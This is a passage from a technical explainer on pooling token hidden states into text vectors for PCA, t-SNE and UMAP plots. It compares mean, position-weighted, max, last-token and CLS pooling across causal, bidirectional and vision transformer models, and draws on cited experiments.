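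Short texts also scatter more than long ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the mean of a 4-token note has a standard deviation of 1.14, against 0.66 for a 100-token complaint. If most thank-you notes are that short, they will form a looser cluster than the complaints, and a reader may conclude that people express thanks in more varied ways than they complain. Averaging the same number of randomly chosen tokens from every text removes this difference. The BOS token causes a separate problem by pushing short texts in one direction.

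Averaging and projection onto fixed PCA axes are both linear, so they can be done in either order. On axes fitted to a token cloud, each text's mean therefore lies exactly at the centre of that text's dots. t-SNE and UMAP are not linear, so a mean plotted with its tokens can land far from them. Fitting PCA to the means usually gives different axes, because averaging removes much of the variation between tokens. This is often why topics appear in a plot of means but not in the token cloud.

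### Signals in a few tokens, and texts about several things

Averaging weakens a signal that only a few tokens carry. In a 100-token message, for example, the three tokens of "broken on arrival" might lie 10 units away from the rest, along an axis where the noise has a standard deviation of 2. They stand out by 5 standard deviations in a token cloud, but they shift the message's mean by only 0.3 units. This shift is 1.5 standard deviations of the mean if the tokens' noise is independent, and less than half of one if the correlation between tokens is 0.1.

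In real models, attention reduces this dilution by copying information to other tokens. Tigges and colleagues found that commas and full stops carry the sentiment of the phrase before them, so more than three tokens may reflect the broken lamp. The number will vary with the model and the layer.

The same dilution affects whole sentences when a text covers several subjects. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, derive how far the average of $k$ sentence vectors lies from the sentences themselves, if each vector has length one. Let $C_{\text{pair}}$ be the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between two of the sentences, and $C_{\text{mean}}$ the average cosine distance from a sentence to the pooled vector. Then

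$$C_{\text{mean}} = 1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{k-1}{k}\,C_{\text{pair}}}.$$

For ten sentences on one subject, with $C_{\text{pair}} = 0.2$, the average cosine distance to the pooled vector is 0.09, so the pooled vector resembles all of them. If the ten vectors are perpendicular, the distance rises to 0.68 and the pooled vector resembles none of the sentences. If a shop message complains about the lamp and praises the driver, its pooled vector will lie between the complaints and the thanks. Enough such messages would form a bridge between the clusters, even though none of their sentences is ambiguous.

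Gao and colleagues tested whether length or variety makes vectors crowd together by building longer texts in three ways. They repeated a sentence up to ten times, joined it to the sentences that followed it, or joined it to random sentences from the same collection. With abstracts of scientific papers and the embedding model bge-large, the average distance between texts fell slowly under repetition and faster with consecutive sentences. With random sentences, it fell about three times as far as with repetition. Variety within a text therefore seems to matter more than length alone. Because the model processed each joined text directly, the result reflects all of its processing of a varied text, not just the averaging.

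Repetition also left each sentence's nearest neighbour almost unchanged. Joining different sentences preserved it only about 70% of the time for pairs, and less often for longer texts. t-SNE and UMAP depend on near neighbours, so their plots would change too. Some of the drop for joined sentences may come from the scoring, because several joined texts can contain the same query sentence and only one of them counts as correct.

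Part of the crowding comes from a direction that all the sentences share, which is easy to remove by subtracting the overall average vector. Averaging preserves this direction and shrinks everything else, so if random sentences have an average cosine similarity of 0.2, averages of ten such sentences have a similarity of about 0.71. Ordinary PCA subtracts the overall average automatically, but t-SNE and UMAP with cosine distance do not, so it is worth subtracting it by hand before using them.

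### The spread that a mean discards

A mean records where a text's tokens are centred and nothing about how they spread. The tokens of one text may vary along one direction and those of another along a different one, and the two means can still coincide. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, propose a score for this loss. They first divide a text's token vectors by the length of their mean, so that the mean has length one. For two texts with means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1, \Sigma_2$, they compute

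$$d_\mu = \tfrac{1}{4}\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2, \qquad d_\Sigma = \tfrac{1}{4}\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2\left(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right),$$

$$\text{collapse} = (1 - d_\mu)\, d_\Sigma.$$

The distance $d_\mu$ compares the centres, and $d_\Sigma$ compares the spreads. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when the centres are close and the spreads differ. For example, two means with a cosine similarity of 0.9 have $d_\mu = 0.05$. If each text's tokens have a total variance of 1 and the two texts vary along perpendicular directions, then $d_\Sigma = 0.5$ and the score is 0.475. If both texts vary equally along the same direction, the score is 0.

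Hara and colleagues averaged the score over 499,500 pairs made from 1,000 Wikipedia texts. They compared four pretrained bidirectional models with versions that other developers had mostly fine-tuned as embedding models. This contrastive fine-tuning pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes others apart.

| Pretrained model | Score | Fine-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.396 | SimCSE 0.193, E5-base 0.029, GTE-base 0.018 |
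| MiniLM | 0.242 | all-MiniLM-L12-v2 0.313, E5-small 0.099, GTE-small 0.055 |
| MPNet | 0.117 | all-mpnet-base-v2 0.100 |
| nomic-bert-2048 | 0.139 | nomic-embed-text-v1.5 0.122 |

Fine-tuning lowered the score for every model except all-MiniLM-L12-v2, though the change was small for two of the four. On a second collection of texts, the nomic model's score also rose slightly.

GTE-base scores low because its token vectors lie close to their text's mean, so there is little spread for mean pooling to discard. Attention explains part of this. Its output at each token is a weighted average over the text, so the outputs are more alike than the inputs. Hara and colleagues found this tendency in every layer of both BERT and GTE-base. But each layer adds the attention output to the token's existing vector, which preserves the differences between tokens. In the last layer of GTE-base, these preserved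 differences are small compared with the part that the tokens share, probably because fine-tuning uses only the mean and so encourages putting the same information in every token.

A PCA plot of two sentences shows the contrast. One is about Virginia Woolf's use of Russell Square, and the other is about the birth and parents of a man named Ghiz. In BERT, the two sets of tokens spread differently around nearly the same centre, and the pair scores 0.618. In GTE-base, they form two separate clumps, and the pair scores 0.024. Plotting means instead of tokens therefore changes little for GTE-base, where both give roughly one location per text, but for BERT it removes the difference in spread and leaves two points in nearly the same place.

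The BERT figure probably overstates how much meaning the means lose. The token vectors of a 25-token text can spread in at most 24 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and two texts' vectors will spread in different dimensions just because the texts contain different words. Scoring two halves of the same text against each other would give a useful baseline.

The score also assumes that a text's total variance is at most 2 after scaling. The first token breaks this assumption in the middle layers of a causal model. If its vector is far longer than the others, the scaled variance is about $T - 1$, or 19 for a 20-token text. Anyone applying the score to Llama would therefore have to drop that token beforehand.

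A plot of means can still show some of the spread within each text, for example with an ellipse around each mean that covers most of that text's tokens. With hundreds of texts, scaling each dot's size by its text's total variance is easier to read.

### Averaging tokens with unequal context

In a bidirectional model, all the tokens in the average have drawn on the same text, but in a causal model each token has drawn only on the text up to that point. For example, counting one token per word, "Thanks for sending me a broken lamp" and "Thanks for sending me a lovely lamp" have identical first five hidden states in a causal model, so only the last two of seven can separate the means. If each of those two differs by 7 units in the same direction, the means differ by 2 units, while the last-token vectors differ by 7.

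*Hierarchical Token Prepending* puts limits on how strongly each kind of vector can respond to a small change in the input. Let $v_i$ be the starting vector of token $i$, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ the normalised vectors after the final layer, and $\bar{y}$ their mean. The entry $A_{j,i}$ of the combined mixing matrix is the share of position $j$ that traces back to token $i$ across all layers. Each row adds up to one, and $A_{j,i} = 0$ when $i > j$. Then

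$$\left\|\frac{\partial y_T}{\partial v_i}\right\| \le K A_{T,i}, \qquad \left\|\frac{\partial \bar{y}}{\partial v_i}\right\| \le \frac{K}{T}\sum_{j=i}^{T} A_{j,i},$$

where $K$ depends on the model and its depth. The proof multiplies a limit for each layer and treats the attention weights as fixed.

The last token's limit uses one entry of the matrix, and the mean's limit uses a whole column. In a simple case, each position gives equal weight to every token up to and including itself, so $A_{j,i} = 1/j$. The limits for a text of four tokens, as multiples of $K$, are as follows, including those for a position-weighted mean.

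| Input token | Last token | Mean | Position-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The plain mean favours early tokens. In a four-token text, the first token feeds into all four positions and the fourth into only one. *MEXA* (2024), which compares sentence vectors across languages, avoids plain averaging for this reason. The bias is a problem when the start of a text is less informative than the rest, for example when all messages open with the same greeting.

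*Hierarchical Token Prepending* reaches a conclusion more favourable to the mean. The paper argues that a single entry $A_{T,i}$ can shrink quickly as layers accumulate, so the last token may retain little information about an early word, while a column sum combines many entries. This is plausible for models of moderate depth, but the mathematics does not prove it, because both formulas are upper limits and a larger limit does not guarantee a stronger response. Each column of the table above adds up to one, so the mean redistributes sensitivity without adding any. The paper also cites a limiting case in which, after very many layers, every position draws only on the first token. The column sums for all other tokens then vanish too, so the mean loses information about those tokens just as the last token does.

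A test on real text gives better support. The paper lengthened the inputs of a sentence-similarity test by joining sentences from pairs with similar human ratings. As the inputs grew longer, similarity judgements based on last-token vectors worsened sharply, while those based on means worsened much less.

### Weighted means

Giving later tokens more weight is a compromise between the mean and the last token. Muennighoff (2022), in *SGPT*, proposed weights that rise in proportion to position:

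$$\phi = \sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{1 + 2 + \dots + T}.$$

Position-weighted mean pooling gives the first token in a 12-token message a weight of 1/78 and the last a weight of 12/78, compared with 1/12 each in a plain mean. Muennighoff introduced the method for GPT-style models that he fine-tuned for search, to allow for the causal mask. In the lamp example, "broken" and "lamp" (or "lovely" and "lamp") together get 46% of the weight instead of 29%, so the two messages move further apart.

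These weights reduce the bias towards early tokens but don't remove it, as the table of limits shows. They also average out less noise than equal weights do. For independent tokens, a position-weighted mean of 100 tokens is about as precise as a plain mean of 75. The last tokens get the most weight, and in customer emails these are often "Kind regards" and a name. If the complaints are signed and the thanks are not, the plot may partly show which emails are signed. The small weight on the first position reduces the effect of a BOS token, but it is still better to drop that token.

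Other schemes weight tokens by attention. Agarwal includes a mean in which each token's weight is the attention it receives, averaged over heads, and *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) also tests hidden states weighted by an importance score derived from attention. In a causal model, the attention sink can badly distort such averages. Weights based on received attention could give nearly half the total to the first token, whose vector is extremely long and almost the same for every text. Excluding the first token and rescaling the other weights would prevent this. Agarwal's two-level mean differs less from the plain mean. It averages the tokens within each of four segments and then averages the results, which equals the plain mean when the segments have the same length.

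Some developers change the model rather than the pooling weights. According to Rastogi, LLM2Vec switches a causal model to bidirectional attention and adapts it so that mean pooling works well. However, a plot of the adapted model's vectors cannot show how the original model arranges texts.

### Prompt tokens and generated tokens

A causal model also computes hidden states for the text it writes, and averaging these states seems to work much better. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) gave 1,024 captions of Wikipedia images, without the images, to Qwen3-14B and asked it to imagine what each scene would look like. The model wrote 128 tokens per caption, beginning with its reasoning, and they saved the final-layer hidden states.

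They then measured how well the captions' vectors matched the images:

1. They pooled the hidden states into one vector per caption, limited the most extreme coordinates and scaled each vector to length one.
2. They computed the similarity of every pair of captions from these vectors.
3. They computed the similarity of every pair of images from the vectors of DINOv2, a model trained on images alone.
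4. They compared the two sets of similarities with centred kernel alignment, a score that is 1 when the patterns agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

A high score means that captions of similar-looking scenes have similar vectors, which is what a plot of captions coloured by scene would need.

| Vector for each caption | Alignment |
|---|---|
| Mean of the generated tokens | 0.41 |
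| Maximum over the generated tokens | 0.35 |
| Attention-weighted mean of the generated tokens | 0.29 |
| Best single position in the generated text | 0.29 |
| Mean of the prompt tokens | 0.18 |

Averaging over more generated tokens raised alignment to well above that of any single position. Averaging over prompt tokens gave no such gain. Their mean scored 0.184, about the same as single tokens near the end of the prompt, compared with 0.410 for the mean of generated tokens. This is consistent with the causal mask, since early prompt tokens cannot attend to most of the caption and so dilute the average.

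The gap between the two means is probably largest at the final layer. Wang and colleagues report that prompt tokens align best at intermediate layers and generated tokens at late ones. The two sets of tokens also contain different information. When given a caption about the closed Poolbeg generating station, Qwen3 recalled in its reasoning that this was a power station in Dublin. A plot of generated tokens therefore shows information the model has recalled and written about a caption, while a plot of prompt tokens shows how the model has processed the caption itself. For the shop messages, asking the model to describe each customer's problem and averaging over the description might give clearer clusters, but these would be clusters of the model's descriptions rather than of the customers' messages.

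Averaging could raise an alignment score even for unrelated data, so Wang and colleagues shuffled the pairs to match each caption with the wrong image. Alignment fell to chance, and averaging no longer helped. They also added random noise to the averaged vectors. The noise lowered alignment for correct pairs, but for shuffled pairs the mean without noise scored no higher than the noisy version. They used a corrected alignment score because the standard one rises with added noise even when the pairs are wrong.

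These controls show that the averaged vectors contain real information about the scenes, but not why averaging helps. Wang and colleagues argue that different tokens hold complementary information. But if every generated token held the same information plus its own noise, averaging would also raise alignment for correct pairs and leave it unchanged for shuffled ones, as in the example with two topics. Mixtures of the beginning, middle and end of a generation did better than each part alone, which fits both explanations. Better evidence for complementary information comes from another data set, where they combined generations about different regions of the same image and got higher alignment than from any one region. Complementary information and noise reduction probably both contribute.

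Word choice alone accounts for some of the alignment. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the generated words and ran them through the model again, alignment fell but stayed above chance.

Alignment at individual positions also tended to rise as the generated text became more specific. Averaged over the captions, the generations passed through four phases: a generic opening, a repetition of the prompt, a recall of relevant facts and a description of the particular scene. However, the words themselves did not always explain the rise. When Wang and colleagues turned off the reasoning step and placed "Let me recall what I know" before the answer, alignment rose sharply at that phrase, before the text mentioned anything about the scene.

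The phases disappeared when OLMo3-7B-Think processed text generated by Qwen3-14B. When Qwen3 processed OLMo3's text, averaging first improved alignment and then worsened it. Wang and colleagues suggest that later tokens conflicted with what Qwen3 had learned, for instance where OLMo3's text placed Poolbeg in Ontario. The result does not always depend on which model processes the text, since Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B produced very similar curves. Still, plots of generated text should normally use hidden states from the model that generated it.

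The phases also affect which tokens belong in the average. If the model's opening takes 20 tokens for one message and 80 for another, their means may differ mainly for that reason. The last generated token is no better, because a 128-token limit cuts the text off at an arbitrary word. Wang and colleagues clustered the captions and compared the clusters with those of the images, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Last-token vectors scored 0.006, means of caption tokens 0.040, and means of generated tokens 0.095. Even the highest score is low, so a plot of the means coloured by image cluster would probably look mixed despite the alignment of 0.41.

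Wang and colleagues also show a PCA plot for one generation, in which the hidden states of single tokens are widely dispersed and the running averages form a compact path. Running averages always form such a path, because the average after $t$ tokens moves only $1/t$ of the distance from the previous average to the new token's hidden state. Even the running averages of random vectors would settle down. The compactness is therefore not evidence of meaning, although the alignment scores are.

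### Max pooling and the choice of axes

Max pooling takes the largest value of each coordinate, so the result depends on the choice of axes. For example, the maximum of two tokens at (3, 0) and (0, 3) is (3, 3). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, take the maximum there and rotate back, we get (3, 0) or (0, 3), depending on the direction of rotation. The mean is (1.5, 1.5) whichever axes we use, and the distance between the tokens also stays the same.

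Max pooling also depends on the sign of a coordinate. If "broken" has the value −8 on a coordinate where all the other tokens are near 0, the maximum is near 0 and the −8 is lost. If the model had happened to store the same information with the opposite sign, the maximum would be 8.

Max pooling works better when a concept has its own coordinate, but the linear classifiers in this literature generally find a concept along a direction that combines many coordinates. If the three unusual tokens in the 100-token message shift by 10 units on a single coordinate with noise of standard deviation 2, the maximum there is about 11.7, compared with 5.0 in a message without such tokens. The mean shifts by only 0.3. If the same 10 units are spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, each coordinate shifts by only 0.16. The max-pooled vector then moves about 0.3 units along the concept's direction, no further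 than the mean does, and has about four times as much noise in that direction.

When the direction of interest is known, it is better to project every token onto it and then take the largest projection for each text. The result does not depend on the coordinate axes, but it is only one number per text, so it supplies only one axis of the plot.

### Length and outliers in max pooling

The maximum also grows with the number of tokens, because a longer text has more chances to include a large value. For independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected maximum is about 1.5 for 10 draws, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. Length alone therefore changes where the dots lie under max pooling as well as how widely they scatter, while under mean pooling it changes only the scatter.

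The effect on a plot can be large because it occurs in every coordinate. For a 12-token message the expected maximum is 1.63, and for a 31-token message it is 2.06. Over 4,096 coordinates, this difference of 0.43 puts the two messages about 27 units apart along one direction. If the coordinates are independent, messages of equal length vary along that direction by only about 0.5 units, so the first PCA axis would show almost nothing but length. Real tokens and coordinates are correlated, which weakens the effect, but the effect can still easily produce two clusters if complaints tend to be longer than thanks. Taking the maximum over the same number of randomly chosen tokens from each text removes this dependence on length.

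Outliers cause the other main problem, since the maximum keeps an extreme value at full size, while the mean divides it by $T$. A BOS token, however, does less harm to a maximum than to a mean. Its huge positive coordinates are the same in every text, so they become constants that PCA subtracts, and the maximum never selects its huge negative ones. The positive values do hide the other tokens' values in those few coordinates.

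Outliers that occur in only some texts, such as newlines with massive activations, are much worse for max pooling. If the BOS token is excluded and one newline has a coordinate of 500, while ordinary tokens stay below 5, every message with such a newline lies about 500 units from every message without one, and the plot separates messages by formatting. In a 100-token message, the same newline would shift the mean by only 5 units. Without a BOS token, max pooling would also preserve the full size of small differences between the first words' massive activations.

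The most direct remedy is to remove these outlier tokens before pooling. Some coordinates may still have much larger values than others in ordinary tokens, and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation across texts keeps them from dominating the PCA axes. This rescaling should come after the outlier tokens are removed, because a coordinate that is 500 in half the texts would still separate those texts from the rest after rescaling.

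## The CLS token and pooling in bidirectional models

In a bidirectional model, every position can draw on the whole text, whereas in a causal model only the last position can. Plots of BERT-style models usually use the CLS token's hidden state or the mean across tokens. However, a vector that can draw on the whole text may not summarize it, and what a CLS plot shows depends largely on how the model was trained.

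### What each position can hold

BERT has no causal mask, so changing "lovely" to "broken" in "Thanks for sending me a lovely lamp" can change the hidden state at every position, including CLS and SEP. The mean therefore doesn't give early words the extra weight that a causal mask would. It still blends different words and positions, and in BERT without further training it discards much of the spread among a text's tokens.

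The CLS token has the same starting vector in every text. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) builds each starting vector by adding three learned vectors, for the token, its position and its segment, and all three are always the same for CLS. In a series of CLS plots by layer, such as the t-SNE plots of sentence constructions in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026), the dots therefore all start at a single point, and whatever separates them later must come through attention. This gives CLS an advantage over the last word of a text, because the dots for last words can separate simply because the words differ.

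In a causal model, the first token's hidden state is the same for every prompt only because of the mask. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade et al., 2026) lets the BOS token attend to the whole prompt at one layer and changes nothing else. On four image-and-text benchmarks, this raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average accuracy from 77.3% with step-by-step prompting alone to 78.6%. The gain is small, but the model was not trained for this, so ordinary attention can apparently collect useful information at the first position. In a plot of 200 different messages, the BOS dots would no longer coincide above the modified layer.

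The last position in BERT is usually SEP. Like CLS, it is the same token every time and can draw on the same text. SEP sometimes works best, though there is no obvious reason it should represent the text. *The landscape of biomedical research* presents a t-SNE map of about 21 million paper abstracts, made with PubMedBERT, a BERT model trained on biomedical papers. Pilot tests compared CLS, SEP and the mean by how well an abstract's ten nearest neighbours predicted its field. SEP scored highest, so the map uses it. This is a single result with field labels taken from journal titles, but it is a good reason to include SEP in a comparison.

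Punctuation still affects the SEP representation. The map leaves out 27,000 unfinished abstracts that did not end in a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, because they grouped together regardless of subject.

### Training tasks for the CLS token

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on two tasks at once. In one, the model predicts masked words from the words around them. In the other, next-sentence prediction, it uses the final CLS vector to predict whether the second of two stretches of text followed the first in the original document. It did in half the pairs, and in the rest the second stretch was random. BERT reached 97% to 98% accuracy on next-sentence prediction.

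A CLS vector can work very well for predicting whether two parts of a text are consecutive and still contain little information about a single text. When the second part is chosen at random, it often comes from a document on another subject, so checking whether the two parts share a topic is probably enough in many cases. A shop message on its own has no second part. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that the CLS vector "is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning", which is further training on a particular task.

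*RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) dropped next-sentence prediction. Models trained without it did as well or slightly better on most tests. For example, accuracy on a set of exam questions rose from 64.2% to 65.6% when the task was removed and each input came from a single document. Devlin and colleagues had found that removing the task hurt performance, but Liu and colleagues suggest that the earlier experiment may have removed the task and kept the paired input.

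RoBERTa learns only to restore masked tokens. *DefSent* (2021) explains that its counterpart to CLS is the start-of-sentence marker. Training doesn't require the marker's final vector to describe the text, but its vectors in earlier layers can still matter because words attend to them. *JTCSE* (2025) reports that the deep layers of BERT-like models pay more attention to SEP or the final punctuation mark than to CLS. This suggests that these models make little use of CLS as a store for the whole text. It doesn't show how much CLS has gathered, because attention to CLS concerns only what other tokens take from it.

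Some libraries return a "pooled output" for BERT, which is the CLS vector after one more trained layer, so it is not a hidden state. For RoBERTa, the weights of that extra layer may be random, because the published model doesn't include them. For a plot, it is safer to take the CLS vector from the first row of the hidden-state table.

### Sentence type and word sense in RoBERTa

RoBERTa's CLS vector contains a good deal of information about a sentence, even though it has no training task of its own. In *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, Storer and Zimmerman wrote commands, statements, questions and exclamations containing the word "run" in various senses. They plotted them twice, once using the CLS vector and once using the vector at "run".

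In the PCA plots, the CLS dots separated by sentence type. The "run" dots were less organised by type. On the third and fourth axes, they appeared to group by sense, while the CLS dots still grouped mainly by type. A plot of only the first two axes would have missed the clearest grouping by sense. Those two axes often account for only about 30% of the variance in such vectors.

A UMAP plot of the CLS vectors showed three clusters for the four sentence types. All the commands fell in one cluster and all the questions in another, but the statements fell in two clusters and the exclamations in all three.

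Punctuation could explain much of this, since questions and exclamations have their own marks. Storer and Zimmerman replaced these marks with full stops and trained classifiers to recognise sentence type from how the CLS vector changes as a sentence grows. Accuracy fell but stayed at 80% or more. They conclude that the classifiers rely heavily on punctuation, but the remaining accuracy means that word order and wording must also carry some of the information. Because the test used classifiers rather than plots, it doesn't show whether the visible clusters would survive. Repeating the PCA plot with a full stop after every sentence would settle that.

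CLS vectors can also group by sense, which complicates the contrast between CLS and "run". In an appendix, Storer and Zimmerman applied k-means, which sorts points into a chosen number of clusters by distance, to the full CLS vectors. The three clusters roughly matched three senses of "run": running a program, running for exercise and running for office.

Both findings may hold. The sense of "run" usually goes with the topic of the sentence, and a sentence about an election differs from one about a treadmill in most of its words. K-means also uses all 768 coordinates, while the plot shows two. But the silhouette scores were only about 0.19 to 0.23, and Storer and Zimmerman compared the clusters with the senses by hand after forming them, which makes it easier to see agreement. Some of the grouping of the "run" vectors could also follow the form of the word, because the sentences include forms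 such as "running", which start from different word vectors.

Tokens other than CLS also hold information about the whole sentence. Garden-path sentences lead the reader to a wrong first interpretation, and Storer and Zimmerman trained classifiers to recognise them from how a token's vector changes as words are added. The classifiers reached about 98.5% accuracy with CLS and 97.8% with the sentence's first word. A plot of first-word vectors from RoBERTa can therefore show properties of entire sentences, mixed with the identity of the word.

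### CLS plots before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually attaches a classifier to the CLS vector and trains the whole model to make that classifier accurate. *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent* (Gawin, 2025) shows how much this can change a plot. Gawin took 3,600 pairs of concepts from a database of common knowledge, 1,200 for each of three relations: category (a dog is an animal), part and whole (a wheel is part of a car) and function (a stove is used for cooking). Gawin gave BERT each pair with SEP between the two concepts, and each dot in the UMAP plots is the CLS vector of one pair.

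Before fine-tuning, the three colours were thoroughly mixed. Afterwards they formed visible clusters with some overlap, and the functional pairs split into two groups. Gawin drew these pairs from three narrower relations ("used for", "causes" and "capable of"), so colouring the dots by those labels might explain the split.

Gawin also compared the distances between full CLS vectors with an ideal pattern in which pairs of the same kind are close and all other pairs are far apart.

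| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the ideal pattern | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy in naming the relation | 79% | 90% |

Because the ideal pattern has only two values, even perfect separation of three equal groups gives a correlation of about 0.82, so 0.77 is close to the maximum. In the fine-tuned model, the correlation began to climb steeply at layer 5 and passed 0.7 by layer 8. A plot from an early layer would look much the same as it did before fine-tuning.

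The second row shows that before fine-tuning, a simple classifier on the CLS vectors already named the relation correctly 79% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to chance with shuffled labels, which supports the view that the vectors did contain information about the relation. Fine-tuning mostly made this existing difference dominate the distances between vectors. *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes* (2022) describes the same mismatch between classifier results and t-SNE plots of BERT vectors, and recommends training a classifier before looking for clusters.

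The plots suggest that relation type isn't a main source of variation in the original CLS vectors. This is a narrower claim than Gawin's conclusion that BERT has no structured concept of these relations until fine-tuning induces one. Clusters after fine-tuning are also weak evidence of a general concept, because the training rewards that separation and a model can memorise its training pairs. Fine-tuning BERT on the shuffled labels and plotting the training pairs would test whether memorisation alone can produce clusters. If it can, only a plot of new pairs could show that the model had learned the relations.

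Fine-tuning can also remove clusters. In *BERT-JEPA*, Gillin, Lalani and colleagues (2026) used t-SNE to plot CLS vectors for sentences in several languages. RoBERTa's vectors formed tight groups by language, while those of its multilingual relative, XLM-RoBERTa, were less strictly grouped. The first PCA axis explained 47% of the variance for RoBERTa and 78% for XLM-RoBERTa. Gillin and colleagues then fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa to give sentences with the same meaning similar CLS vectors. Afterwards, the languages overlapped much more, and the first axis explained 34% of the variance.

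When the first axis of a PCA plot holds 78% of the variance, the other axes can show little, so it is worth checking what the first axis follows, such as language or length. RoBERTa's language groups may also have a simple cause, since Liu and colleagues trained it on English text and its tokenizer may break other languages into rare fragments. If some of the 200 shop messages were in Spanish, a CLS plot could easily separate Spanish from English before it separated complaints from thanks.

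### Sentence-BERT and later encoders

Early users of BERT took either the CLS vector or the mean of the token vectors, mostly without testing either. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) tested both in *Sentence-BERT*. They computed the cosine similarity between the vectors for pairs of sentences, then its rank correlation with human similarity ratings, multiplied by 100. They also trained classifiers on the same kinds of vectors for seven tasks, such as predicting the sentiment of product reviews. As a baseline, they used GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignore context.

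| Vector | Match with similarity ratings | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of GloVe vectors | 61.3 | 81.5% |
| Mean of BERT vectors | 54.8 | 84.9% |
| BERT CLS vector | 29.2 | 84.7% |

CLS did almost as well as the mean with a classifier but far worse with cosine similarity. Reimers and Gurevych explain that a classifier can give some coordinates more weight than others, while cosine similarity treats them all alike. Euclidean distance gave roughly the same results as cosine. Since t-SNE and UMAP start from such distances, the first column, where BERT's mean scores well above CLS, is the better guide to how a plot will look.

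To fix this, they ran both sentences of a pair through the same BERT, pooled each into one vector and trained the model by comparing the two vectors. They tried this with two kinds of training data and again measured how well the results matched similarity ratings.

| Pooling during training | Trained on logical relations between sentences | Trained on similarity ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80.8 | 87.4 |
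| CLS | 79.8 | 86.6 |
| Max | 79.1 | 69.9 |

After training, CLS pooling performed nearly as well as mean pooling. The model is trained through the pooled vector, so it learns to put useful information in the positions that the pooling rule uses. Max pooling performed about as well on the first kind of data but much worse on the second. Reimers and Gurevych made mean pooling their default.

Later encoders use different pooling rules. *Learning representations of learning representations* (2024), a t-SNE study of machine-learning abstracts, lists SBERT, DeCLUTR-sci and ST5 as trained with mean pooling, and SciNCL, SPECTER2 and SimCSE as trained with CLS pooling. It uses each model's own rule, which is the sensible default for a plot. In *Sentence Representation Learning with Generative Objective rather than Contrastive Objective* (2022), CLS scored 77.7 and the mean 76.2 on one group of similarity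 tests, but the mean scored slightly higher on another test. *EmbeddingGemma* (2025) compared the first token, the last token, the mean and a learned attention-weighted average for a newer embedding model. The mean did best, even though the learned average had many more adjustable parameters.

For models without such training, the evidence mostly favours the mean. *Semantic maps and metrics for science using deep transformer encoders* (2021) found that CLS vectors failed to distinguish between papers from two specialist journals. The mean from ordinary BERT did better than the CLS vector from SciBERT, a version trained on scientific papers, so the pooling rule mattered more than training on scientific text.

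The result was similar for scanned documents. *Unsupervised Document and Template Clustering using Multimodal Embeddings* (2025) used LayoutLM, a BERT-style model that also encodes where words are on the page. K-means clusters matched the true document groups better with the mean (0.71) than with CLS (0.55), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The gap was larger with a method that chooses the number of clusters itself, which scored 0.69 with the mean and 0.47 with CLS.

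Special tokens are best left out of a mean over token positions because, like a BOS token, they have more weight in the mean when the text is short. The study of science maps left CLS out of its mean.

### Images: CLS, patches and registers

Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token, usually with a CLS token in front. Every patch can attend to every other, so the choices resemble those for BERT. With 100 customer photos of damaged goods, a CLS plot has 100 dots and may show which photos are alike. If each photo is 224 by 224 pixels and each patch is 14 by 14, a patch plot has 25,600 dots and may separate patches of lamp shade from patches of cardboard and carpet. Some designs, such as Swin and PVT, have no CLS token, and their standard image vector is the mean over patches.

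*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) found that some image patches in uninformative background areas get vectors with very large norms because the model reuses them for internal computation. These patches carry little information about their own part of the image and more about the image as a whole. In a PCA plot they can dominate the first axis, as BOS tokens do in Llama, and a reader may mistake them for a distinct kind of region.

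Darcet and colleagues solved this by training models with a few extra tokens, called registers, which the model uses for its internal work instead of the patches. This makes the patch vectors much smoother. Registers don't correspond to any part of the image, so a patch plot should leave them out along with CLS. For existing models, *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes how to imitate registers without retraining, by editing the activity of the neurons that produce the long vectors.

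Only some models have these outliers. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) confirmed them in large models and also found them in smaller ones, including DeiT3-S and OpenCLIP-B, but not in DINO or DINOv2-B. The paper also found patches in DINOv2-L that receive a lot of attention but don't have long vectors, so an attention map can't identify the patches that will distort a plot.

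Measuring vector lengths directly is more reliable, but a fixed percentage cut-off can remove normal patches. Baxevanakis and colleagues label the longest 2% of patches in each model as outliers. That rule would remove 512 of the 25,600 dots even from a model without real outliers. It is better to look at the distribution of lengths first and remove patches only if there is a separate group of very long vectors.

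## Experiments that compare the choices on the same data

Most experiments that compare token rules score the vectors rather than the plots. They train a classifier on the vectors, compare the vectors' similarities with human ratings, or test how well a vector predicts the next token. A high score means that the rule kept the relevant information, but a two-dimensional plot may still not show it.

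### What a classifier finds and a plot misses

Sadeghi and Becker start from the Fisher discriminant, the direction with the largest ratio of variance between groups to variance within them:

$$w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

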